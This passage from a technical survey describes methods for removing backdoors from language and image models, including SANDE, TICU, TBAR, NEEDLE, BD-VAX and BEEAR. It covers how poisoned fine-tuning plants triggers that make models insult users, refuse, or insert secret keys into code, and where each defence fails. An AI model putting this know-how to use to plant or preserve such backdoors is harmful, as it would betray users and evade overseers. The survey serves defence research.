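The result is perpendicular to $g_c$, so a very small step along it leaves the clean loss almost unchanged. In tests with six attacks and two network architectures, the method lowered the attack success rate by an average of 96.3 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 83.7 points. Robust accuracy usually means accuracy on triggered inputs. If it does here, the model stopped assigning the attacker's label to about one triggered input in eight but still misclassified it. Some of these errors are probably mistakes that a clean model would also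 make, but others could be trigger shifting.

Ascent does not have to use the attacker's label at all. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, adapt distillation, in which a student model normally learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is the frozen backdoored model, and the student is a copy with a trainable LoRA correction. Training pushes the student away from the teacher on suspected poisoned inputs, while ordinary training on clean inputs preserves its accuracy. To measure the distance between their outputs, the researchers use the KL divergence. If the student gives class $k$ probability $s_k$ and the teacher gives it $t_k$, this is

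$$D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,t)=\sum_k s_k\log\frac{s_k}{t_k},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

Unlike the loss in plain ascent, this divergence has an upper limit as long as the teacher gives every class some probability. It is largest when the student puts all its probability on the class to which the teacher gave the least. In the headline example, that class happens to be business, the correct one. If the teacher had given business 0.07 and world news 0.03, the divergence would be largest when the student chose world news with full probability. The loss contains no information about the correct label of a poisoned input, so trigger shifting can still occur.

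DUP finds its suspected inputs while the model is in use. Its detector measures how far an input's activations lie from those of clean inputs in three selected layers, and whether a single direction dominates the changes between layers. The researchers tested it on three datasets and four models, with four kinds of trigger. On average, it missed 6.3% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the clean ones. The best earlier detector they tried missed 32.5% of the poisoned inputs. DUP's detector did worse than its average in some tests. For BERT on film reviews, for example, it missed 44% of the inputs with a sentence-pattern trigger.

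Hu and colleagues report that the whole procedure greatly reduces attack success while maintaining clean accuracy. But the detector's false alarms could matter in deployment, where triggers may be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the trigger. At the average error rates, the detector would flag about 94 of them, along with about 584 clean inputs. Unlearning on everything it flagged would mostly push the student away from normal answers.

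### Overwriting the target behaviour

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, object to ascent on different grounds. A backdoored response can contain a good answer as well as the attacker's text. For example, the model might insult the user and then list the herbs they asked about. If $r_t$ is the insult and $y$ is the list, the log probability of the whole response is

$$\log p_{\theta'}(r_t,y\mid\tau(x))=\log p_{\theta'}(r_t\mid\tau(x))+\log p_{\theta'}(y\mid\tau(x),r_t).$$

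Ascent lowers the sum, so it can make the model unlearn the list along with the insult. Li and colleagues base this argument on the loss and do not test ascent. A defender could avoid this problem by applying ascent only to the words of the insult, but the loss would still not specify what the model should write instead.

Overwriting does specify it. The defender takes ordinary prompts with good answers, inserts the trigger into each prompt, leaves the answer unchanged and minimises

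$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwrite}}(\theta')=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_{\theta'}(y\mid\tau(x)).$$

For the BadMagic backdoor, one training example would be the question about herbs with BadMagic in it, followed by the normal list. The defender needs only the trigger and a supply of good answers, not the attacker's poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (four billion) by fine-tuning each on two instruction datasets in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. The phrase "Current year 2023" made the models answer "You are stupid" at least 99.9% of the time. After overwriting with 10,000 examples, the attack success rate was no higher than 0.02% for any combination of model and dataset. Scores on three sets of knowledge and science questions changed by between -1.9 and +2.1 percentage points. By contrast, direct preference optimisation,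 a common method of safety training, left the attack success rate at 99.8% or above.

These results are strong, but they don't show how well the repaired models answer prompts that contain the trigger. The researchers only counted responses that contained the insult, and they ran the knowledge tests without the trigger. Overwriting trains the models to answer prompts with the trigger, so they probably do well, but a defender should check.

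### Replacing an unknown trigger with a simulated one

SANDE, the full method of Li and colleagues, extends overwriting to cases where the defender has seen the bad response but cannot identify the trigger. The defender first builds a substitute for the trigger, called a parrot prompt, which is a short sequence of trainable embeddings placed in front of an ordinary prompt. The defender freezes the model and trains only these embeddings until they make the model produce the insult. The embeddings do not have to correspond to real words.

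The defender then freezes the embeddings and trains the model to give normal answers when they are present. If the substitute activates the backdoor through mostly the same weights as the real trigger, removing the substitute's effect should also weaken the real trigger's. In the four cases above, the attack success rate with the real trigger fell to between 0% and 0.34%. It fell to 0.13% or less even when Li and colleagues trained the substitute to produce only the first token of the insult. They also tried four other pairs of trigger and insult in Qwen1.5, where the highest success rate after the defence was 1.35%.

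Using the substitute reduces the model's ordinary performance more than using the real trigger does. Across all these backdoors, the largest fall on any knowledge test was 6.8 percentage points when the defender knew the whole insult and 8.1 points when they knew only its first token. SANDE also relies on the attacker's text coming at the start of the response. That holds for an insult but not for a backdoor that inserts a line halfway through a program.

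### A backdoor that overwriting left in place

Kim and colleagues tested overwriting on a wider range of target behaviours with a much smaller repair set. They took 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, inserted the trigger into every prompt, and made five training passes over the set. The table gives the attack success rate after overwriting, in per cent. Before overwriting, every rate was at least 97.5%.

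| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Insult | Year prefix | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stock refusal | BadMagic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stock refusal | Year prefix | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Secret key in code | Year prefix | 91.5 | 90.0 |

A hundred examples were enough to remove the insult and refusal backdoors, but they had little effect on the code backdoor. This is probably because the repair examples came from the wrong kind of task, though this is an inference and not a finding of Kim and colleagues. The code backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. When the researchers planted it, they included prompts on other subjects that contained the trigger but had normal answers, so the models had already learned to ignore the trigger outside coding. Alpaca's general instructions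 would then mostly train the models to do what they already did.

The changes in the models' output probabilities fit this explanation. On triggered coding prompts, overwriting changed the probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.07 per token. It changed them about as much on untriggered coding prompts, so it seems to have had no specific effect on the response to the trigger. NEEDLE, a weight-editing method that did remove the code backdoor, changed the probabilities on triggered coding prompts by 0.75 to 0.85 per token.

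A direct test would repeat the repair using triggered coding prompts with clean code as the answers, but Kim and colleagues did not do this. Changing the dataset alone does not seem to make overwriting fail. Li and colleagues removed several backdoors from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca using examples from OpenOrca, another collection of general instructions. These backdoors, however, did not depend on the subject of the prompt. A defender should therefore try the trigger on many kinds of request before choosing the repair data, and include every kind that produces the target behaviour.

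Overwriting also changes the model's output on prompts without the trigger. Averaged over all six backdoors, it changed the probabilities on these prompts by a KL divergence of 0.50 per token in Gemma and 0.55 in Qwen. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the trigger changed them by 0.54 and 0.57, so most of the effect seems to come from the extra training on Alpaca rather than from the trigger in the prompts. Average scores on general-ability benchmarks rose slightly in both models.

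### Training for the same output with and without the trigger

Overwriting trains the model on one fixed answer to each triggered prompt. Another approach is to compare the model's output on the same text with and without the trigger, and to train until the trigger makes no difference. Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), the method of Chapagain and colleagues, does this for text classifiers. The defender takes a clean example $(x,y)$, adds an estimated trigger to get $\tau(x)$, and minimises

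$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TICU}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

With $p=p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)$ for the output on the clean text, $q=p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))$ for the output on the triggered text, and $h$ for the model's internal representation of a text, the four terms for one example are

$$\begin{aligned}
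\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}&=-\log p_{\theta'}(y\mid x),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}&=D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}&=1-\cos\bigl(h(x),h(\tau(x))\bigr),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}&=\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The prediction term contributes most to making the two outputs agree. A model that called every review positive would make this term zero, so the clean term prevents this by training the model on the correct labels. The representation term pushes the model's internal vectors for the two texts towards the same direction. The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values. Chapagain and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1, $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.05 in all their tests.

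Unlike ascent, this loss penalises any change that the trigger causes, including a shift to a new wrong label. Pinsker's inequality implies that if $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$, adding the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to ten percentage points. This limit applies only to texts and triggers for which the divergence is that small. Training reduces the divergence on the defender's examples, but that doesn't guarantee a small divergence for the real trigger if the defender estimated it badly.

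Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. They mainly measured the gap in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the best of plain ascent, NPO and RGA in 30 of the 45 combinations. Its clearest advantage was on the film reviews where NPO had shifted the trigger. TICU brought triggered accuracy there to 79.4%, almost the same as the retrained model's 79.0%. Its attack success rate was 20.0%, compared with 6.0% for NPO, so a defender who looked only at attack success would have picked the worse repair.

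Most of the other wins were small. In 21 of the 30, TICU's gap was smaller than its rival's by less than one percentage point, and each result is an average of only three runs. By attack success rate, TICU beat its rival in fewer than half of the combinations.

Chapagain and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. Removing the prediction term raised the attack success rate in every combination they tried, while removing the representation term usually had a smaller effect. The largest increase came from removing the term that keeps the weights near their starting point. For Qwen2 on news headlines with a rare-word trigger, the rate rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is surprising because the term pulls the weights back towards the backdoored model, but the researchers think it stabilises training.

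When the trigger is a sentence pattern, some of the remaining attack success comes from rewriting the text to fit the pattern. In a hate-speech dataset, BERT still gave the attacker's label to 47.6% of triggered texts, but its accuracy on triggered texts was within 0.2 percentage points of the retrained model's.

TICU failed with Mistral on news headlines. It lowered the attack success rate for the sentence pattern only from 99.8% to 69.1%, and triggered accuracy reached 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining. This case still counts among TICU's 30 wins because the best ascent method had slightly lower triggered accuracy, at 45.9%.

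The comparison does not include overwriting, a simpler method that also trains on triggered text, so it is unclear how much of TICU's gain comes from comparing whole outputs and internal representations and how much comes from just training on triggered examples with their correct labels. Chapagain and colleagues have not yet tried TICU on models that write free text.

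## Editing the weights that carry the link

To remove a backdoor, a defender can edit the weights directly instead of relying on training to determine which ones change. Direct editing takes little or no training, but the defender needs some idea of which parts of the network carry the link between trigger and target behaviour. Researchers have looked for the link in both the attention and MLP parts of the transformer layer, and have come to different conclusions about where it is.

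### Attention heads or MLP layers

The attention half of a layer consists of many heads, each of which copies information from its own set of earlier tokens. The layer adds the heads' outputs together, so a researcher can replace or delete one head's contribution without changing the others.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this to search for the attention heads behind a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor made the models label world news as sports, another made them give a stock refusal after "Current year: 2024", and a third made them comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

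They averaged each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt over many triggered prompts. Then they gave the model a clean prompt, replaced one head's output with that average, and measured the effect on the attacker's response. When they disabled the heads that mattered most, about 30 of this Llama model's 1,024 (3%), the attack success rate fell by more than 90%.

They built a backdoor vector from the same heads. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream at a single point raised the attack success rate on clean prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on triggered prompts to as little as 0.39%. These interventions change activations while the model runs. A defender can disable a head permanently by zeroing the columns of the attention output matrix that read from it. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, reproduces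 both results but argues that the attack success rate overstates how well the backdoor has been removed.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found evidence that attention plays a part in the backdoor. It took one attention head at a time in the layers most important to the backdoor and made that head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

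Some of these heads also serve other functions. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and acquired their backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another phrase does the same for German. The researchers listed the ten heads that did most to pass on the trigger's effect, and the ten that did most to keep ordinary French or German text in its own language. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, whereas two random lists would usually share none.

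Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Removing these heads to stop the backdoor would therefore also damage the model's German. The two larger models' predictions of French text worsened much less. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default language for these models.

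Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, reached a different conclusion by looking at weights instead of activations. Poisoned fine-tuning adds an update to the model's weight matrices, and Li and Kim deleted parts of that update from a backdoored Llama 2 chat model. Deleting the MLP updates removed the backdoor, while deleting the attention updates did not.

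They then deleted the MLP updates from runs of consecutive layers. The backdoor survived until they had done this to at least 12 layers, or four to six if they deleted the attention updates too. It also survived when they shuffled the updates between layers. They conclude that many MLP layers store the association redundantly, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) had already named MLPs as the most important part of the mechanism in much smaller models.

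The choice of model cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both Yu and colleagues and Li and Kim used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But Yu and colleagues disabled whole heads, along with everything those heads could do before the attack, while Li and Kim removed only what the poisoned training had added to the heads.

Both results can be true of the same model. Only attention moves information between tokens, so some heads must carry the signal from the trigger to the response. If existing heads already do this well enough, poisoned training only has to change how the MLP layers respond to the signal. Disabling the heads would then stop the backdoor, while undoing their training would not. This explanation is an inference, and applying both interventions to the same backdoored model would test it.

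Differences between models still matter. In Mistral, another model with seven billion parameters, Li and Kim found that suppressing MLP components alone left a high attack success rate. The rate was 53.3% when they suppressed 40% of the MLP channels together with two attention heads, and 8.1% when they suppressed the same share of channels with eight heads. The type of backdoor may also matter, since Li and Kim argue that backdoors in classifiers often depend on only a few heads. But that cannot be the full explanation, because Yu and colleagues also tested a backdoor that produces free text.

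A part of the network can respond strongly to a trigger without being a good place to edit. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some late-layer features contributed strongly to the model's choice of French over English, but changing them did not control the backdoor. They seem to help produce the French after earlier layers have selected it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French backdoor in the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position, and the signal then crosses the middle layers in directions perpendicular to those for natural language. Editing the middle layers might therefore remove the backdoor with less damage to ordinary French than disabling the shared heads.

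### Subtracting a trigger vector

A defender can estimate how the backdoor changed all the weights instead of locating the ones that carry the link. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* introduces TBAR, a method for this. It builds on task arithmetic, which represents a learned task as the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Adding this difference to a model's weights can give it the skill, and subtracting the difference can remove the skill.

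The defender first collects a small set of triggered examples with the attacker's labels and trains the backdoored model further on them, which strengthens the backdoor. If $\theta$ are the backdoored weights and $\theta_+$ the weights after this extra training, the trigger vector and the repaired weights are

$$v=\theta_+-\theta,\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha v.$$

The defender tries several values of the positive number $\alpha$ on a small validation set and keeps the best one.

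This is closely related to gradient ascent. Suppose the extra training takes a single step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g$ of the loss on the triggered examples. Then $v=-\eta g$ and $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\eta g$, which is exactly a step of ascent. The methods differ when training continues, because ascent calculates each new step from weights it has already damaged, whereas TBAR trains normally and then moves in a straight line in the opposite direction. In the experiments, TBAR stayed stable as training went on, while ascent did not.

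Subtracting the vector leaves other behaviour alone only if the weights have a property called weight disentanglement. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $c$ the change that carries the ordinary task and $v$ the change that carries the backdoor. For a model with output $f(x;\theta)$, the property requires that

$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c c+\alpha_v v)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c c)&\text{if }x\text{ is clean},\\ f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_v v)&\text{if }x\text{ has the trigger}.\end{cases}$$

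If this holds, changing $\alpha_v$ has no effect on clean inputs, so the defender can reduce it to zero without any loss there.

The researchers tested the property on CLIP. They estimated $v$, defined $c$ as the rest of the change since pretraining, and counted how often predictions changed when they combined the two. Predictions rarely changed over a wide range of $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_v$. Part of this agreement follows from the definition of $c$, because $\theta_0+c$ at full strength is the repaired model. The test on clean images therefore shows only that the repair left most clean predictions unchanged. The test on triggered images is new evidence that the trigger vector can produce the backdoor without the ordinary task.

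Even perfect disentanglement would not fully restore accuracy on triggered images. With $\alpha_v=0$, the formula gives a triggered image the pretrained model's prediction, without the benefit of the ordinary fine-tuning. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, pretrained CLIP classified 61.5% of images correctly, compared with 74.4% after the poisoned fine-tuning. The main results include the attack success rate and clean accuracy but not accuracy on triggered images, so they do not show how close the repaired models come to answering as if the trigger were absent.

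The method works very well by those two measures. The researchers poisoned 3% of the training images with one of three triggers: a small patch, noise over the whole image or a slight warping. They used 2,000 triggered examples to estimate each vector. They also tested whether a vector from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, could repair models trained on other data. The table gives both results in per cent. The starting values in the transfer test were within half a percentage point of those shown.

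| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR, own vector | ASR, ImageNet vector | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, own vector | Clean accuracy, ImageNet vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, patch | 91.4 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| SUN397, noise | 99.9 | 0.00 | 5.08 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| SUN397, warping | 99.6 | 0.00 | 1.72 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR100, patch | 100.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
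| CIFAR100, noise | 100.0 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR100, warping | 99.7 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.4 |

The transfer to SUN397 is more surprising, because the attacker had linked the trigger to a different label there than in the ImageNet model. The vector seems to capture a general response to the trigger as well as the specific wrong answer. But transfer can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell by about 12 points for the noise trigger on SUN397.

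TBAR also worked when the researchers poisoned all of CLIP through image captions. In the larger of two versions, 1,500 triggered examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 0.2% for four attacks, including BadCLIP. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. Using more examples did not clearly improve the results, so having the right trigger is probably what matters.

When they did not know the trigger, the researchers reconstructed a substitute with DECREE and found the attacker's label by checking which class the substitute produced. The real trigger kept weakening after the substitute had stopped working, so they increased $\alpha$ for about ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell too far. In the smaller version of CLIP, this reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for all three triggers they could reconstruct and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points. In the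 larger version, the patch still worked 15.3% of the time. This method cannot defend against BadCLIP, because DECREE does not detect it.

These experiments all used image models or CLIP. A class label is a much simpler target than a long piece of text, and it is unclear whether backdoors in chat models separate as cleanly from ordinary behaviour.

### Removing a direction from what the layers write

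NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for the backdoor in the activations of a language model and then changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer produce it. To estimate the backdoor direction, the researchers take 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of the responses. If the averages are $\boldsymbol{\mu}^t$ with the trigger and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^o$ without it, the direction $\mathbf{b}$ is

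$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\boldsymbol{\mu}^t-\boldsymbol{\mu}^o,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{b}}=\boldsymbol{\delta}-\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}^o\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}^o\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}^o,\qquad \mathbf{b}=\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{b}}}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{b}}\rVert}.$$

The middle step removes the part of the difference that points along the ordinary average, so that the edit does not weaken what normal responses have in common.

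Averaging the direction over the whole response is important. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, removing a direction estimated at the last token of the prompt left the attack success rate at 100%, while removing one averaged over all the response tokens cut it to 5.5%. When the researchers translated the directions into words, they found "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor, "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor, and fragments of the trigger such as "MAGIC". A random direction gave unrelated words.

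The simplest edit is plain weight orthogonalisation. A layer adds $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}$ to the residual stream, which is a mixture of the columns of $\mathbf{W}$. The edit

$$\mathbf{W}'=\mathbf{W}-\mathbf{b}\,(\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{W})$$

removes the part of each column that lies along $\mathbf{b}$. After it, $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{W}'\mathbf{z}=0$ for every $\mathbf{z}$, so the matrix cannot write along the backdoor direction whatever the input.

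The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four perpendicular refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful prompts. The first is the average difference between the two groups, and the other three capture the main ways individual pairs differ from that average. One direction would not be enough, because blocking the first in one layer of Gemma reduced refusals on a set of harmful prompts from 95.3% to 48.4%, while blocking all four reduced them to 18.0%.

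Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the matrix with the four refusal directions as its columns. The protected edit changes the weights only along $\mathbf{u}$, the part of $\mathbf{b}$ that lies outside those directions:

$$\mathbf{u}=(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top)\,\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{W}^{(1)}=\mathbf{W}-\frac{\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{W})}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}.$$

Two dimensions are enough to see the difference. Take the backdoor direction $\mathbf{b}=(0.8,0.6)$, a single refusal direction $\mathbf{r}=(0,1)$ and a weight column $\mathbf{w}=(1,1)$. The column's component along $\mathbf{b}$ is $0.8+0.6=1.4$. Plain removal gives

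$$(1,1)-1.4\,(0.8,0.6)=(-0.12,\,0.16).$$

The backdoor component is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 1 to 0.16. For the protected edit, $\mathbf{u}=(0.8,0)$ and $\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2=0.64$, so the result is

$$(1,1)-\frac{1.4}{0.64}\,(0.8,0)=(-0.75,\,1).$$

The refusal component is still 1, and the backdoor component is $0.8\times(-0.75)+0.6\times1=0$.

The protection requires a larger change to the weights, with a length of 1.75 in this example instead of 1.4. If the overlap between $\mathbf{b}$ and the refusal directions is $c$, the change grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 1.25 for the overlap of 0.6 here. If $\mathbf{b}$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, $\mathbf{u}$ would be zero and no edit could satisfy both requirements.

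A further problem arises because the layers depend on each other. An edit to one layer changes the inputs of the next, so refusal can drift even if every matrix preserves its own refusal component. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order, changing the attention and MLP output matrices in each. It then measures the drift $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the refusal components at a sample of token positions $i$, and fits a correction to the MLP matrix by minimising

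$$\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{C}\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ are the MLP's internal activations, $\mathbf{C}$ converts them into the missing amounts of refusal, and the second term keeps the correction small. The layer adds these amounts along directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{b}$, so the correction cannot restore the backdoor. In the two-dimensional example, $(-0.75,1)$ is the only direction that adds one unit of refusal and no backdoor.

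Averaged over the six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. On ordinary prompts, it changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.03 per token in Gemma and 0.11 in Qwen, compared with at least 0.5 for overwriting. General ability fell by less than 1% on average. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, NEEDLE reduced the insult rate from 100% to 0.5%. The rate also fell to 5% and 2% in two smaller models that the researchers had backdoored by training all the weights, so the method does not rely on LoRA having confined the backdoor to a small correction.

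Refusal is protected well but not completely. In Gemma, the share of harmful prompts that received harmful answers rose for all six backdoors, by between 0.5 and 9.1 percentage points. In Qwen, the share fell by an average of 3.7 points, but only because it fell by 28.5 points in one model. Without that model, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the Gemma model with the BadMagic insult. This model gave harmful answers to 47.5% of harmful prompts before repair.

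| Version of NEEDLE | ASR (%) | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Loss of general ability (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.0 | 5.83 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| No protection of refusal | 5.5 | 14.01 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| One refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.62 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Four directions, edited in one step | 3.0 | 7.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Four directions, no drift correction | 2.0 | 6.70 | -0.31 | 0.04 |
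| Full method on layers 1 to 22 | 0.0 | 2.48 | 3.45 | 0.21 |
| Full method on layers 1 to 34 | 0.0 | 2.08 | 4.05 | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions instead of one. The drift correction adds little, since the difference between 6.70 and 5.83 points is only six or seven of the 749 harmful prompts. Also editing the early layers removes the backdoor completely and protects refusal better, but it changes ordinary outputs about four times as much. A defender who cares more about safety than general ability might reasonably prefer to edit those layers too.

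NEEDLE is weakest against refusal backdoors, which shows that a large overlap between the backdoor and refusal directions makes removal harder. The overlap averaged 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen, where these backdoors survived most often. At 0.86, the protected edit has to be almost twice as large as plain removal. For the code backdoors, the overlap was below 0.2.

NEEDLE depends on knowing the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. Kim and colleagues did not test it against backdoors designed to avoid a single clear direction, or check whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

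### Finding the changes that many backdoors share

Li and Kim designed their method, BD-VAX, for a defender who does not know the trigger. The method builds on their finding that MLP layers store the link between trigger and behaviour. If different backdoors change the same parts of those layers, a defender can find those parts by planting new backdoors in copies of the suspicious model.

The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. One copy in each pair trains on 500 ordinary examples, and the other trains on the same examples plus versions with an invented trigger and target behaviour. For instance, "PurpleWolf" might produce "You are garbage!" in one pair, and "RedGhost" "You are trash!" in another. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's weights gives the change $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$. This largely cancels out whatever was already in the suspicious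 model, including the original backdoor.

The defender then scores each MLP channel, the set of weights belonging to one internal feature. With $N$ pairs, the score of channel $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert+\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{i<l}\,\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

The first term is high if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. In the smaller Llama 2 model, Li and Kim reset the top 3% of channels to random values. When the suspicious part was a LoRA correction, they zeroed 35% of its MLP channels instead. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

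Li and Kim tested the method on five ways of inserting triggers. With access to all the weights, it reduced the average attack success rate for insults from 28.2% to 2.1% in the smaller Llama 2 model and from 52.4% to 3.2% in the larger, 13-billion-parameter one. Three of the five insult backdoors in the smaller model were already weak, working on fewer than 14% of triggered prompts before the repair. The refusal backdoors were a harder test. Their average rate fell from 82.0% to 6.7% in the smaller model, but only from 84.8% to 26.5% in the larger one. For a backdoor that inserts a malicious line into code, the rate fell from 67.4% to 2.0% in a seven-billion-parameter coding model.

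Shared direction contributes less than the method's rationale suggests. On one refusal backdoor, ranking channels only by the size of their changes left an attack success rate of 10.3%, almost the same as the 10.7% for the combined score, while ranking only by shared direction left 77.0%. The combined score preserved about half a point more general ability. Using several pairs clearly helps, since the attack success rate on this backdoor was 40.9% with one pair and 10.7% with six.

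The defender does not need to know the trigger, but does seem to need some idea of the target behaviour. Editing the channels that Li and Kim identified from insult backdoors also worked on insult backdoors with other kinds of trigger, leaving attack success rates of 5% or less. When they edited the same channels to remove a refusal backdoor, the attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for channels identified from refusals.

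BD-VAX did much worse when Kim and colleagues tested it on their own backdoors. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after each repair.

| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, BD-VAX | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Insult | Year prefix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Stock refusal | BadMagic | 0.0 | 96.5 | 11.5 | 54.5 |
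| Stock refusal | Year prefix | 6.5 | 71.5 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 74.0 |
| Secret key in code | Year prefix | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

The comparison favours NEEDLE, which had the exact trigger while BD-VAX had none. Kim and colleagues also kept the 35% setting that Li and Kim had chosen for Llama 2, although Li and Kim found that the best setting varies between models and that Mistral also needed changes to its attention heads. The invented target behaviours may have been too different from the real ones, which would explain why BD-VAX did well on insults but often failed on refusals and code. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor would have the same difficulty, because without a triggered prompt they cannot tell which setting or invented behaviour is right.

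## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A defender who has found neither the trigger nor any poisoned examples can still try to weaken whatever the trigger acts on inside the model. One way is to search for changes to the model's activations that produce bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite them. Another is to plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then remove it in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. BD-VAX also plants backdoors, but only to identify which weights to edit.

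### Searching for a disturbance instead of a trigger

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied six backdoored models, with triggers at the start or the end of the prompt. They compared activations in the ninth of 32 layers for prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was.

This observation makes the search much easier. A defender can't try every possible string of tokens, but gradient descent can find a vector that moves the activations in the same way. The defender needs a set of harmful prompts $x_i$, each with a safe response $y_i^s$, such as a refusal, and an unwanted response $y_i^h$, which can be just the word "Sure". Let $p_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)$ be the probability of response $y$ when the defender adds the disturbance $\delta$ to the activations of one middle layer. The inner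 step keeps the weights fixed and looks for a single disturbance that works on all $N$ prompts:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_i^h\mid x_i;\delta)+\log p_\theta(y_i^s\mid x_i;\delta)\bigr].$$

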